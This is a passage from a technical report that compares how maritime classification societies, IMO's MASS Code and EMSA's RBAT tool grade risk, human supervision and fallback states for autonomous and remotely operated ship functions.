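Assigning a grade can also end the discussion of a function's safety. Once everyone agrees that a function is low risk, the applicant has a list to complete, and completing it can be mistaken for showing that the system is safe. Littlewood and Strigini warn of this in their 2011 article. They consider it reasonable in principle to demand stricter practices for more critical software, as IEC 61508 does, but add that good practice does not guarantee a reliable result. They found it astonishing that users of that standard still did not agree on what a system's integrity level proves about its reliability. There is even less experience with ABS's levels, which are newer.

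*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the underlying standard, recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at level 4, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

As a safeguard, ABS requires a separate risk assessment for every function, whatever its grade. The assessment is intended to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", a common principle in safety law and engineering under which an owner keeps reducing a risk until further measures would cost far too much for the benefit. A low-risk function could therefore still need a second power supply if the assessment showed a serious hazard and the supply was cheap. Whether this happens depends on the applicant's analysts and the ABS reviewer, because "reasonably practicable" is open to argument and both could easily stop at the minimum list.

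### A safeguard without a measured success rate

The hardest criticism to answer is that ABS gives credit for a human safeguard without knowing how often it works. Designers have to show that a backup battery lasts long enough, and the surveyor tests it, but nobody has to show what share of failures an officer will catch.

If ABS demanded a proven success rate for takeovers, no applicant could supply one yet, and giving no credit at all would treat a bridge with an attentive officer the same as an empty one. Fleet experience could eventually provide the figure. At one failure per 10,000 hours, 100 ships would produce about 88 takeovers a year, so 299 consecutive successes would take at least 3.4 years. That record would support a 99% claim, but only for the mix of situations in which the failures happened.

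Even with a good average, multiplying the chance that the function fails by the chance that the officer misses the failure could be misleading, because the two may not be independent. Software engineers once assumed that separately written versions of a program would fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 such versions each handled a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody.

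Fog is hard for cameras and officers alike. Suppose that a function and its officer perform as follows.

| Conditions | Share of encounters | Function fails | Officer misses the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Fog | 10% | 5% | 30% |

Averaged over all encounters, the function's failure rate is 0.59% and the officer's miss rate is 4.8%. Multiplying the two averages gives about 3 uncorrected failures in 10,000 encounters. Calculating the two conditions separately gives about 15, nearly all in fog. The function fails about 59 times in 10,000 encounters, so the officer misses about 26% of the failures. These figures are invented, but averages make supervision look better than it is whenever both the machine and the person are more likely to fail in the same conditions.

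An applicant could reduce this error by excluding the conditions in which both do badly from the operational envelope, or by giving the officer a source of information that fog does not affect. ABS could also ask for evidence about takeovers in the worst permitted conditions instead of typical ones. A few dozen timed trials in simulated fog would not prove a 99% success rate, but they could show that a claimed 90% rate was false.

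## How other classification societies grade the same functions

ABS records on a ship's certificate both how closely someone watches a function and how dangerous its failure would be. The labels of DNV, ClassNK and Bureau Veritas mainly describe who or what runs the function, and from where. The table shows the ABS and DNV labels now in use. ClassNK (2020) set out its label in guidelines for automated and autonomous operation, and Bureau Veritas (2022) presented its own in slides.

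| Label | Machine's share of the work | Location | Human takeover | Consequence of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS: AUTONOMOUS, REMOTE-CON | Autonomous or remote control | Supervisor on board or remote | How closely the operator watches | Category I to III, as a comment |
| DNV: AROS | Four modes | Control on board, off the ship or both | Depends on the mode | None |
| ClassNK: four indexes | None, some or all decisions | Where the decisions are made | Whether a person or a computer handles a failure | None |
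| Bureau Veritas: SMART | Four groups | None | None | None |

None of the four labels includes the likelihood of a failure.

### DNV's AROS notations

DNV's Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships (AROS) notations took effect on 1 January 2025. They cover navigation, engineering, operational and safety functions. DNV sorts each function into one of four modes of operation and by where people control it. DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* explains the modes.

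| DNV mode | Who decides and acts | Closest ABS term |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A person somewhere other than the ship | Remote control function |
| Decision support | A person, with advice from the system | Smart system |
| Supervised autonomy | The system, without waiting for approval. A person sees its intentions in real time and can stop or override it | Autonomous function under close supervision |
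| Full autonomy | The system. A person overrides it only in exceptional circumstances | Autonomous function with as-needed supervision |

DNV gives the example of a ship with the notations AROS-NAV(DS,SA,HC) and AROS-ENG(RC,HC). Its navigation system advises the officers on parts of the voyage (decision support, DS) and steers under supervision on others (supervised autonomy, SA). RC means people can control the machinery remotely, and HC (hybrid control) means both the crew and operators elsewhere can run the function. One AROS label can therefore cover a watch whose mode changes along the route, which is awkward to express in ABS's matrix. The label does not show which mode applies to which part of the voyage, so a reader still needs the concept of operations.

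DNV does not mention a counterpart to ABS's low, medium and high levels in its descriptions of AROS. Two of its engineers, Mariah Kurtinaitis Joukes and Are Jørgensen, describe a scheme that combines a risk-based process, in which DNV examines each project individually, with a set of functional requirements. Jørgensen calls the process "deliberately broad". Joukes says the requirements vary with the system and the notation the owner wants. In general, a ship with an AROS notation has to respond to abnormal events, and to monitor and respond to incidents that could harm people, the environment or the vessel.

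The mode and the control location help determine which requirements apply, as the supervision level does for ABS. The AROS label has no equivalent of ABS's consequence category. The risk-based process addresses how bad a failure would be instead.

DNV, ClassNK, Bureau Veritas and Lloyd's Register do consider the consequences of failure when they grade individual computer systems. All four belong to IACS, so they grade these systems from I to III under E22. They therefore have the same gap as ABS for software inside the navigation equipment that SOLAS requires.

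### The guideline behind AROS

The risk-based process comes from DNV-CG-0264, a guideline that DNV first published in 2018. The next edition, DNV's *Autonomous and remotely operated ships* (2021), runs to 110 pages and covers four kinds of operation:

- an officer on board keeps the navigational watch with the help of decision support, for example for the look-out;
- people in a remote centre keep the navigational watch, with nobody on board to help them navigate or use the radio;
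- people in a remote centre keep the engineering watch, and crew on board assist them;
- people in a remote centre keep the engineering watch with nobody on board to assist.

All four keep a person in charge of the watch, and none describes a machine that decides and acts by itself under supervision. DNV's new AROS notations include a mode for that, and DNV updated its guideline to match them. Ocean News' *DNV Celebrates Advances in Ship Autonomy* reports that both the notations and the guideline were out for industry comment in 2024.

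An applicant to DNV goes through Concept Qualification, System Qualification or both. Concept Qualification covers a whole vessel. According to DNV's *Autoremote vessels*, owners can use it for ideas that challenge current regulations and so need explicit approval from the maritime administration. DNV reviews the concept of operations, the safety, design and maintenance philosophies, the verification plans and the test reports. System Qualification assesses whether one technology can safely do what its maker claims. According to DNV's *Autoremote systems*, it covers performance, reliability, availability and maintainability as well as safety. DNV says there is no "one-size-fits all" approach to either process.

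Jørgensen adds that some developers do not know what they are going to do until they have "tried and failed a bit". DNV can therefore evaluate the safety of a pilot phase before the design is final. This suits new technology better than a fixed list, which is meant for developers who already know what their system is.

The drawback is that applicants find it harder to predict what DNV will ask for. Vogler, Sames and colleagues, who work at DNV, write that earlier projects relied on separate qualifications and broad guidelines, which led to inconsistent interpretations of safety expectations and a lot of engineering work. They present AROS as more repeatable because new projects can reuse technology that has already qualified. They also write that the industry still lacks quantitative performance measures, standard test methods that work in different operating conditions, and clearer competency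 standards for remote operators.

The lack of quantitative measures is a particular problem for DNV, which aims for autonomous and remotely operated ships to be at least as safe as conventional ones. Without numbers, two reviewers could disagree about whether the same evidence meets that standard. ABS does not have such numbers either, but its applicants can look up the risk level and the requirements that come with it before starting the design.

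DNV and ABS start from a similar view of the crew. Jørgensen notes that people often cause incidents on conventional ships but also stop small incidents from becoming catastrophes. He concludes that autonomous systems have to be very robust. ABS gives credit for human monitoring for the same reason.

### ClassNK's four indexes

ClassNK published version 1.0 of its guidelines in January 2020. It thought uniform requirements might be inappropriate because designs differ so much, so it sorts systems by four indexes. One is the operational envelope, which ClassNK calls the operational design domain. The other three each run from 0 to II.

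| Index | 0 | I | II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of automation | People perform all decision-making tasks | Computers perform some | Computers perform all |
| Scope of remote operation | Everything happens on board | Some tasks happen at a remote centre | All tasks happen at a remote centre |
| Fallback executor | People | People and computers share the job | Computers |

Decision-making tasks are awareness of the situation, the decision and the action. Fallback means the countermeasures when the system fails or leaves its envelope.

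ClassNK says that the indexes identify a system and do not give an absolute level of automation. However, the same indexes can describe very different systems. In ClassNK's list of typical combinations, I, I and 0 cover both a person on board working with a computer ashore and a computer on board working with a person ashore. ABS would treat these two arrangements differently, because its matrix gives a lot of weight to whether a person on board supervises the function.

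ClassNK requires more than ABS does about the handover from computer to person. The supplier's documents must cover how long the transfer takes, how the person will be able to respond properly, and what happens if the person responsible for fallback does not respond. ClassNK's example hazards include an officer who has dozed off and a transfer that leaves too little time. If operators need three minutes but have only 140 seconds, as in the earlier shore-operator example, the supplier's documents should show the problem. However, ClassNK sets no maximum transfer time, and the time does not change the category.

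The guidelines also use "minimum risk condition" differently from Rødseth and colleagues, who use it for a fallback state. For ClassNK it is the minimum seaworthiness that the ship should maintain throughout. In ClassNK's example, an automated navigation system works only in the open sea, and the officer on watch steers by hand when the traffic becomes too dense for the system's calculations. The ship has left the system's envelope but is still in its minimum risk condition, and can return to automated navigation when the traffic thins out. If the system breaks down, the ship cannot return to automated navigation until somebody repairs the system, which could take the rest of the voyage if there is no crew on board.

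ClassNK does not grade severity or likelihood, and applicants can base the risk assessment on a comparison with conventional ships. For emergencies such as a fire or a failed rudder, it asks applicants only to confirm that the outcome would be no worse than on a conventional ship, not to make such events rarer. This standard is still strict for a ship with no crew. For example, an applicant who wanted to sail a ship like the Dali without engineers would have to show that the results of a blackout would be no worse without an electrician to restore power by hand.

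ClassNK normally expects one risk assessment when the supplier develops the system and another when a shipyard installs it. It may accept omitting the second if the hazards are fairly easy to identify, and gives the example of an automated manoeuvring or docking system whose operational envelope excludes congested waters, night and poor visibility. ClassNK thus takes some account of exposure to danger, whereas a quiet route makes no difference in ABS's matrix.

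That example seems too generous. A function could make the earlier tug-and-barge mistake on a clear day in open water, and none of the three exclusions would prevent it. The first assessment should catch this mistake, but it is supposed to focus on the system itself, before anyone knows which ship will carry it.

ClassNK refers suppliers to "appropriate standards" such as IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 for software development. Both standards have their own integrity levels, so severity and human control may be taken into account through them. ClassNK does not say which integrity level a collision-avoidance system should reach.

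### Bureau Veritas and Lloyd's Register

Bureau Veritas, a French society, gives its main recommendations in a guidance note, *NI641 Guidelines for autonomous shipping* (October 2019). The note covers systems on smart ships that can make decisions and act with or without human supervision. That edition was still current in 2026, according to Bureau Veritas' *Rules for classification, Rule Notes and Guidance Notes*.

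Bureau Veritas says in *Different Degrees of Automation* (2024) that it determines autonomy from two factors, the degree of automation and the degree of control. The degree of automation is how much decision-making authority people give the system. Both factors describe how a ship works, not the consequences of a failure.

The SMART notation in the 2022 slides combines a letter for the scope of the system with a number for its group. The letters include H for hull, M for machinery and N for navigation. Group 1 is a computer-based ship, 2 a connected ship, 3 an augmented ship, and 4 a remotely operated and autonomous ship. Remotely controlled and autonomous navigation would therefore both be N4, although remotely controlled navigation depends on a person and a radio link for every decision and autonomous navigation may not. Bureau Veritas issued a new edition of its rules for SMART systems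 in July 2026, so the codes may have changed.

Bureau Veritas also has separate documents for unmanned surface vessels (July 2022) and machine-learning systems (October 2025), so the developer of a learned collision-avoidance model may need to consult several. ABS grades both the function and the machine-learning requirements in one document.

Maritime Professional's *LR Defines 'Autonomy Levels' for Ship Design and Operation* (2016) describes the first scale from Lloyd's Register, the British society. It had six levels, up to AL 6, a fully autonomous ship that nobody needs to access during a mission. Maritime London reports that Lloyd's Register later renamed them "accessibility" levels when it clarified the differences between automation, remote monitoring and control, and full autonomy. The new name suits the scale better because people ashore may have access to the systems of a fully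 crewed ship that makes no decisions by itself. The procedure for assigning notes to autonomous and remote access ships dates from January 2019, and Lloyd's Register's *Digital ships* lists it among the publications the society is updating.

Lloyd's Register's *Code for Unmanned Marine Systems* (2017) sets performance requirements for unmanned craft on or below the surface. A designer can meet them by applying existing class rules, codes or standards where these are relevant, and has to use a risk-based assessment where none exist. The amount of analysis therefore depends on how new the design is. A conventional rudder on an unmanned craft could meet the requirements under existing rules even though its failure would be dangerous, while a novel but harmless system would need an assessment. The code does not cover operator training or qualification.

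### Collision avoidance with only a remote operator

For example, a cargo ship might have onboard collision-avoidance software that detects traffic, chooses a manoeuvre and carries it out while an officer on the bridge watches it continuously. The owner might then replace that officer with an operator watching from ashore.

| Society | Officer on the bridge | Operator ashore only | What the move adds |
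|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | Low risk | High risk | A fixed list of extra requirements |
| DNV | Navigation, supervised autonomy, control on board | Navigation, supervised autonomy, control off the ship | Probably Concept Qualification, and guidance on remote centres and communication links |
| ClassNK | Automation II, remote operation 0, fallback 0 | The same indexes | Requirements for remote operation, and tests that ClassNK decides case by case |

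ABS bases the extra work on a function's level, while DNV probably bases it on whether the function challenges existing law. International crewing rules assume an officer on board, so removing that officer challenges them and calls for Concept Qualification. If an officer stays on the bridge to supervise a new system, there may be no such challenge, and the supplier could put the system through System Qualification alone, without a review of the whole vessel concept.

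DNV's trigger works well here because the operation that breaks with the rules is also the more dangerous one, but that is not always the case. A remote engineering watch might need the flag State's consent even on a ship that could drift safely for a day. A new decision-support system could also mislead an officer in a crowded strait without conflicting with any crewing rule, and DNV would have to identify that risk when it qualifies the system.

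ClassNK's categories do not change. The second index records where decisions are made, and the software stays on the ship. The third is 0 because a person handles fallback, which ClassNK says may happen on board or ashore. These three numbers alone would therefore not show that the bridge was now empty. The full notation also identifies the task and the operational envelope, which may cover support from ashore.

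ClassNK's checks change for remote operation. Its chapter on the subject requires a communication link with enough speed and capacity, a fallback if the link becomes inadequate, and a clear statement of who has final authority. Remote operators must have the knowledge, experience and ability for the job, and ClassNK may verify this. The risk assessment has to consider poor communication, oversights by the remote operator and cyberattacks.

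For either ship, ClassNK may require simulator tests with human participants, because it considers expert judgement useful for questions such as when to start an avoiding manoeuvre. A surveyor attends these tests, which must include the handover to the crew, the worst conditions that testers cannot create at sea, rare situations and the fallback. The tests are closer to a real test of the operator than anything in ABS's list, but ClassNK decides whether to require them, while ABS's requirements for a high-risk function are the same for every applicant.

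The burden therefore rises in all three schemes, but only ABS sets the increase in advance. The difference narrows if the owner removes the whole crew, because ABS also considers unmanned vessels case by case.

### Approvals in principle, type approvals and notations

News reports often describe any of several documents as approval of an autonomous ship. ClassNK separates them by what they cover and who applies.

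| Document | What it covers | Who applies |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in principle | A concept, if the applicant wants an early opinion | Concept designer |
| Type approval | A finished system | System supplier |
| Class notation | One ship with the system installed and tested | System integrator |

An approval in principle adds nothing to a ship's class record. In June 2024, DNV gave one to Kongsberg Maritime's "Chief to Shore", which would move a key role from the ship to a control centre on land. ABS gave the same kind of approval to VesselWise and Hanwha Ocean in 2025. ClassNK also issues technology qualification statements, which fall outside this sequence. Sea and Job's *ClassNK awards first technology qualification statement to Japan Marine Sciences* reports that the first went to ARS, software that predicts the movements of surrounding ships and plans how to avoid them, after a risk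 assessment and simulation tests.

A type approval goes further, because it covers a product that many ships can use. DNV recently gave one to HiNAS Control, a navigation support system from AVIKUS, the software maker in ABS's ore-carrier study. The Maritime Executive's *Japan and South Korea Advance Autonomous Navigation* (2026) reports that AVIKUS spent three years with DNV defining the safety requirements and how to verify them. AVIKUS says ships can now install the system without additional verification.

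A type approval can show that a system works as specified, but the supplier does not know who will watch it on a particular ship or how much room that ship needs to turn. ClassNK's 2020 guidelines require each ship to have its own design approval and onboard tests, even when the system already has type approval. In ABS's scheme, the same product could be part of a low-risk function on one ship and a high-risk function on another.

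The clearest recent cases of class approval for whole ships are in Japan, where four vessels took part in MEGURI2040, a programme the Nippon Foundation started in 2020 to develop ships that can sail without a crew.

| Ship | Approval | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Olympia Dream Seto, passenger ferry | ClassNK certification | December 2025 |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2, which carries lorries | ClassNK certification | 27 January 2026 |
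| Hokuren Maru No. 2 | Ministry's statutory inspection | 9 February 2026 |
| Mikage, container ship | Ministry's certification | 25 March 2026 |
| Genbu, container ship | ClassNK notation AUTO-Nav2(All) | Announced in April 2026 |

The Maritime Executive's *Japan Certifies Its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation* (2026) reports that ClassNK certified the Hokuren Maru No. 2 and the transport ministry inspected it 13 days later, which shows the division between class and State. K Line fitted new sensors to the 173-metre ship, which dates from 2016. Its route from Hokkaido is busy with fishing boats and subject to fog and rough weather, so it is a harder test than an open-ocean crossing. In its first tests, in 2023, the autonomous navigation system achieved an average operational rate of 96%. If that means the share of time the system was in use, the crew navigated for about one hour in every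 25. The developers have since improved the system.

The Maritime Executive's reports give no risk grade for any of these ships, which makes them hard to place in ABS's matrix. The available facts don't settle their supervision level either. *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* says that all four may operate commercially without human pilots under certain conditions, and that centres on land monitor them by satellite. It compares them to Level 4 on the scale for self-driving cars, where the vehicle handles its own failures within set limits. ClassNK would put such a ship at II for fallback.

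On 27 March 2026, one of those centres supported the Genbu at a pier in Tokyo and the ferry in the Seto Inland Sea at the same time. This shows that the links and displays can serve two ships at once. It is weaker evidence that one person could supervise both, because a centre can have several operators. To decide whether either ship had continuous supervision, ABS would need to know how many people were on duty and what each was watching.

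## Risk assessment for flag State approval

A ship with an ABS notation for autonomous collision avoidance still needs its flag State's consent to sail with fewer people than assumed in international law. ABS uses the risk level to decide how much evidence it wants about one function, but the flag State has to judge whether the whole ship will be as safe as a conventional one.

In the ore-carrier study with Polaris Shipping, ABS's matrix would probably rate collision avoidance as medium risk while the bridge is empty and an officer is on call. Whatever the rating, the international collision regulations require a look-out, and only the flag State can accept another arrangement in place of an officer on the bridge.

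### Equivalence with a conventional ship

SOLAS lets a flag State accept an alternative to a required fitting or arrangement if the State is satisfied, by trial or otherwise, that the alternative is at least as effective. IMO's circular on the approval of "alternatives and equivalents", MSC.1/Circ.1455, gives a general procedure for such decisions. A designer could also use it for an unusual engine room, as it is not specific to autonomous ships. The applicant, whom IMO calls the submitter, has to convince the flag State that the new design is as safe as the arrangement it replaces.

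Accident records can't show that a new autonomous ship is at least as safe as a conventional one. If conventional ships of some type have one serious collision in every 500 ship-years, the owners of an autonomous version would need about 1,500 ship-years without a serious collision to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. That would take a fleet of 20 ships 75 years. The flag State therefore has to rely on analysis, tests and operating limits.

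States have approved autonomous ships on their own authority. Japan's transport ministry inspected the Hokuren Maru No. 2 in February 2026 and certified the Mikage in March, before IMO had adopted any code for such ships.

### IMO's code for autonomous ships

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026, and it took effect on a voluntary basis on 1 July. The code applies to cargo ships with autonomous or remotely controlled functions, and only where the flag State considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. The technology must support or replace work that the crew would otherwise do in controlling the ship, so more automation alone does not bring a ship under the code. The code excludes passenger ships, such as the Japanese ferry Olympia Dream Seto.

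IMO based the approval process on the main principles of the circular. The submitter develops a preliminary design around the concept of operations, and the flag State approves the design and a test plan. Simulations and trials follow, then final approval and operation. These steps may overlap. The flag State can issue a provisional certificate that lets a ship start operating during its trials, but only for a set period and area.

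An approved ship carries a safety certificate with a record attached. The record describes the concept of operations, summarises which tasks people and machines perform, analyses where the ship departs from existing rules and lists the remote centres that may operate it. Its listed contents do not include a class risk level. Each centre also needs a certificate for every ship it operates. A classification society may issue these certificates on the flag State's behalf, so the same society could grade a ship's functions under its own rules and certify the ship under the code. The safety certificate lapses when the ship changes flag, whatever its class notation.

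### Risk assessment under the code

ABS gives every function a level and a matching list of requirements, but IMO has no grades. The amount of detail depends on how complex, new and risky the ship is. The submitter and the flag State agree on the criteria for judging the ship, and the submitter may assess it as a whole or function by function. A submitter who assesses functions individually also has to consider how each one affects the others. For example, a ballast function that pumps water to correct the heel from a sharp turn could pass on its own but still cause problems when combined with collision avoidance.

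IMO distinguishes random, systematic and systemic hazards. Systematic failures come from inadequate work processes, such as never testing the software in rain. Systemic failures come from flaws in the structure of the whole system, including interactions that nobody foresaw. This definition expressly includes more than broken components, so it is clearer than ABS's consequence table in covering functions that run but make bad decisions.

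The assessment also has to cover single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, such as the Dali's blackout. The main defence should be independent layers of protection, their number proportionate to the risk. IMO does not say how many layers a given risk calls for. It also defines an intolerable risk only as one that is neither negligible nor tolerable, so the flag State has to decide which risks are intolerable.

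When something changes in operation, the company has to repeat the affected part of the assessment. IMO gives the example of a remote centre whose operators are approved to control one ship. If the company adds a second ship, the flag State may need to review the assumptions behind the first approval. Neither IMO nor ABS limits the number of ships per operator, but IMO's example raises the issue explicitly.

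### Operational envelope and fallback states

IMO distinguishes the limits of the whole ship from those of each system on it. The ship's operational envelope describes what the ship can do and where, including traffic, weather, communication coverage and the limits that apply to different modes during one voyage. Each autonomous or remotely controlled system has narrower limits, called its operational design domain. A system can leave its domain while the ship remains within its envelope.

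| Condition | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | The ship is within its envelope | Clear weather, with all systems working |
| Degraded state | One system is outside its limits, but the ship is still within its envelope | Fog blinds the cameras, and an operator ashore steers by radar |
| Fallback state | The ship cannot stay within its envelope and enters a condition planned in advance | The link to shore also fails, and the ship stops and holds its position |
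| Unsafe state | The ship is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state | The ship sails on through the fog with nobody in control |

Under IMO's rule, every autonomous or remotely controlled system should be able to detect whether it is within its own limits. ABS requires this kind of automatic monitoring only for machine-learning models in high-risk functions. IMO's rule would close this gap in the ABS scheme for an officer who comes to the bridge only when an alarm sounds, because the system would have to recognise when fog, for example, put it outside its limits, whatever its risk grade.

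The submitter has to define each fallback state in advance, assess its risks and make it possible to test. A fallback state should not make the situation worse for people, other ships, infrastructure or the environment. The ship must notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state. A ship may need several fallback states, because stopping suits open water better than a shipping lane. Depending on the risk assessment, more than one independent fallback state should be available at any time. The ship should also be able to drop its anchor automatically or by remote control. If no planned fallback state works, the company uses its contingency plans.

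The Dali shows how hard these rules would be to meet in a narrow channel. A fallback that relied on the engine or thrusters would have failed when the ship lost power, and dropping the anchor would probably not have been enough. A submitter would need a fallback that works without the main switchboard, such as an escort tug, or would have to keep the ship out of the channel.

Under other, firmer rules, the ship should stay under control or enter a fallback state after a fire in any single compartment directly linked to its control. This resembles equipment class 3 for dynamic positioning, which requires a vessel to hold its position after losing a whole compartment. The link between ship and shore should also keep its full capacity after a single failure, even for functions that a classification society has graded as low risk.

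### Human ability to intervene

The crew and remote operators in charge should always be able and prepared to take over from an autonomous function "without risk to the outcome of the task". Every takeover carries some risk, so nobody could meet this requirement literally, but it sets a demanding aim. A crew member who is asleep and needs 20 minutes to reach the controls is hardly prepared, although ABS's as-needed level could cover that arrangement.

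IMO asks for "ample time" to understand the situation and take control, but like ABS it doesn't specify how many minutes. It is more specific about override equipment. The means of overriding a navigation system should be simple, independent of the system it controls, and effective immediately. To be independent, it would need to be something like a switch that disconnects the computer from the steering gear.

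For remote operation, control should never be possible from two places at once, and displays on the ship and ashore should show which location has control. ABS requires such displays for autonomous functions but leaves the applicant to set, in its procedures, which of two operators has priority. Remote operators also need qualifications at least equal to those the international training convention requires of seafarers, plus training for remote work.

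A human master remains responsible for the ship in every mode of operation. The master may be ashore only when nobody else is on board, so the ore carrier's master would stay aboard even if an operator ashore supervised navigation. If one engineer joined an otherwise empty ship for a voyage, the master would have to be aboard too.

### From voluntary code to binding rules

The code is voluntary, and most of its provisions use "should" instead of "must". According to IMO (2026), a working group will start work in December 2026 on a framework for an experience-building phase, which will collect evidence from ships that use the code. IMO plans to develop the mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, with a new chapter in SOLAS to support it.

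IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that Saudi Arabia proposed provisions on human-automation interaction and that the committee decided it would be better to consider them in that phase. The code therefore relies on human takeover before IMO has dealt with the evidence on how well it works. One delegation thought there was too little experience to decide whether a remote centre can count as part of the bridge, but the final text lets each flag State treat it that way.

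Some delegations also argued that the 2030 date should not take precedence over the quality of the rules, and others pointed out that many developing countries lack the technical expertise to oversee such ships. When one of these countries is the flag State, the classification society that advises on a ship may in practice decide whether it is approved.

The phase could supply the figures on failures and takeovers that neither ABS nor IMO has. Japan proposed a standard feedback form, and One Sea, an industry association, proposed standard data collection. The code already requires ships to log data, but they need to keep it for only 30 days. If a function fails on average once in 10,000 hours, a 30-day log of continuous running has about a 7% chance of containing a failure. Somebody would have to collect the logs ashore to estimate a failure rate.

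Flag State approval does not guarantee entry to another country's waters. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* raised conformity with the law of the sea as an issue in the draft resolution's call on coastal States to admit autonomous ships. The adopted resolution urges governments to facilitate these ships' safe operation, provided they are satisfied that the ships comply with the code and any additional measures needed in their own jurisdiction. An owner trading between two countries may therefore have to satisfy both governments as well as the flag State.

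### The European risk assessment tool

IMO leaves the choice of risk assessment method open, but a footnote lists suitable references, including STPA, IEC 61508 and the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), which DNV built for EMSA. RBAT is intended to show whether a new use of automation or remote control is at least as safe as conventional shipping, which is also the flag State's test. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024) divides the assessment into 19 steps.

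| Part | Steps | What the analysts do |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the automation | 1–4 | Break the ship's mission into functions and record who or what performs each one |
| Analyse hazards | 5–10 | Find out how each function could become unsafe and how bad the result could be |
| Analyse safeguards | 11–15 | Decide which safeguards count and rate how effective they are |
| Evaluate risk | 16–18 | Determine the risk level and test how it depends on supervision |
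| Control risk | 19 | Add measures, and record assumptions that someone must check later |

The analysts start with the ship's mission, such as carrying cargo between two ports. They divide it into phases, such as arrival in port, and then into operations, such as docking. For each operation, they list the control functions it needs and split these into control actions until a single "agent", a person or a piece of software, is responsible for each one. If two agents still share an action, the analysts split it again or name the agent that decides. They also list every other system and person the action depends on. An ABS supervision code contains none of this detail, although much of it should appear in the concept of operations.

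For each action, the analysts go through eight prompts that resemble those of STPA. The action might be missing, unnecessary, too early or late, too much or too little, stopped too soon, continued too long, beyond the system's abilities, or rejected by the receiving system. The prompt about ability covers a function that steers the ship between a tug and its barge even though all its equipment is working.

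There are also six types of cause: random hardware failures, systematic failures, systemic failures, operator errors, environmental conditions and deliberate acts. That makes 48 combinations for one function, and 1,440 for a ship with 30 functions. Analysts don't have to study a combination in full if they note that it has no effect on safety, or that it has the same accident and safeguards as another. A reviewer should read those notes as carefully as the full scenarios, because a wrong note removes a hazard from the analysis.

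### What replaced probability

The version of RBAT in EMSA's *Specific MASS Concepts & Risk Evaluation Technique Proposed for Testing the RBAT* (2021) rated risk by how severe the worst outcome would be and how effective the safeguards were. DNV left probability out of the tool because software failures are hard to predict.

The current version adds exposure, the share of time in which the conditions for an accident are present. A ship can't run aground in deep water or collide with another ship unless one is nearby. Analysts can estimate exposure from charts and traffic records without knowing how often the software fails.

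| Exposure | Share of operating time in the mission phase | Or how often the condition occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Less than 1% | Once in 100 missions or less |
| Medium | 1% to 10% | Once in 10 missions or less |
| High | More than 10% | More than once in 10 missions |

DNV adapted this scale from ISO 26262, the car standard, and uses a separate risk matrix for each exposure level. In the earlier example of two routes, other ships were close enough to be a danger 30% of the time on one and 0.5% on the other. Under RBAT, exposure would be high on the first and low on the second, while ABS would give the function the same level on both. Rating exposure separately also avoids the awkward result that the ore carrier's collision avoidance gets a higher grade in the empty ocean than near the coast.

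How analysts divide the voyage into phases can change the exposure. If a ship spends half an hour of a 20-hour passage crossing a busy shipping lane, the crossing takes up 2.5% of the passage and exposure is medium. If the analysts treat the crossing as a separate phase, exposure is high. Kvinnesland and colleagues tell analysts to choose the phase in which the worst outcome is most likely, an instruction ABS doesn't give, but analysts still decide where each phase begins and ends. A flag State should check those boundaries before it accepts a low or medium rating.

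In an optional step, an applicant can lower the risk level by giving a credible argument that a failure is unlikely. Without this step, measures that only make failures rarer, such as inspection and maintenance, do not lower the risk level.

### Slowing down for the berth

Kvinnesland and colleagues use the example of the control action "adjust speed" on a ship manoeuvring in port. The agent is the ship's propulsion control software, which takes its commands from the autonomous navigation system, depends on the ship's power supply, and has a backup joystick in the remote centre.

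| Step | Entry for "adjust speed" |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The action is missing |
| Unsafe condition | The ship fails to slow down |
| Cause | Random hardware, systematic or systemic failure |
| Condition that makes an accident possible | Structures on the shore |
| Exposure | High |
| Operating restriction | Speed below 5 knots |
| Worst outcome without safeguards | The ship hits the dock |
| Harm to people and the environment | Significant: one serious injury or several injuries, and temporary effects on a confined area |
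| Harm to the ship and its schedule | Minor: minor damage and less than a day's delay |

The severity rating assumes that no safeguard works, but it takes the operating restriction into account. A speed limit can greatly reduce the harm from hitting another ship. It helps less if the ship hits a kayak, so analysts may need a separate scenario for small boats. Unlike ABS's consequence category, RBAT also grades the scale of the harm, from injuries upwards.

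If the failure happens 150 metres from the dock, the ship will hit it in 58 seconds at 5 knots. The designers propose four safeguards.

| Proposed safeguard | Whether it should count |
|---|---|
| The system switches to a second speed controller | For hardware faults that the system detects, but not for a software fault that both controllers share |
| An operator ashore watches continuously and uses the joystick | Yes, if the joystick can reach the thrusters without the failed software |
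| An operator ashore responds to an alert | No, if the failure is silent or the operator needs a minute to take over |
| Separate software compares speed with distance and reverses the thrusters | Yes, if it has its own sensors and its own path to the thrusters |

An operator who notices the problem after 10 seconds and needs another 20 to act still has about 73 metres in which to stop the ship. Whether that is enough depends on the ship's stopping distance, which a sea trial could measure. If a cargo ship needs 200 metres to stop, the continuous watch would not be an effective safeguard in this case, and the designers would have to lower the speed limit or give the operator an earlier warning.

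The analysts then rate the overall effectiveness of the safeguards on a scale from low to extremely high. They combine this rating with severity and exposure to find the risk level. If the level is too high, the designers add or improve safeguards until the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The ratings depend on judgement, so they could vary between analysts, as Ball and Watt found among people using risk matrices.

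### Supervision as one safeguard among several

ABS would probably put this docking function in Category III. The risk level would then be low if an operator on board watched continuously and high if the operator did so from shore. The four safeguards would change the level only if they changed where the operator was or how closely the operator watched. Installing the separate braking software would make the ship safer but would not lower the ABS level.

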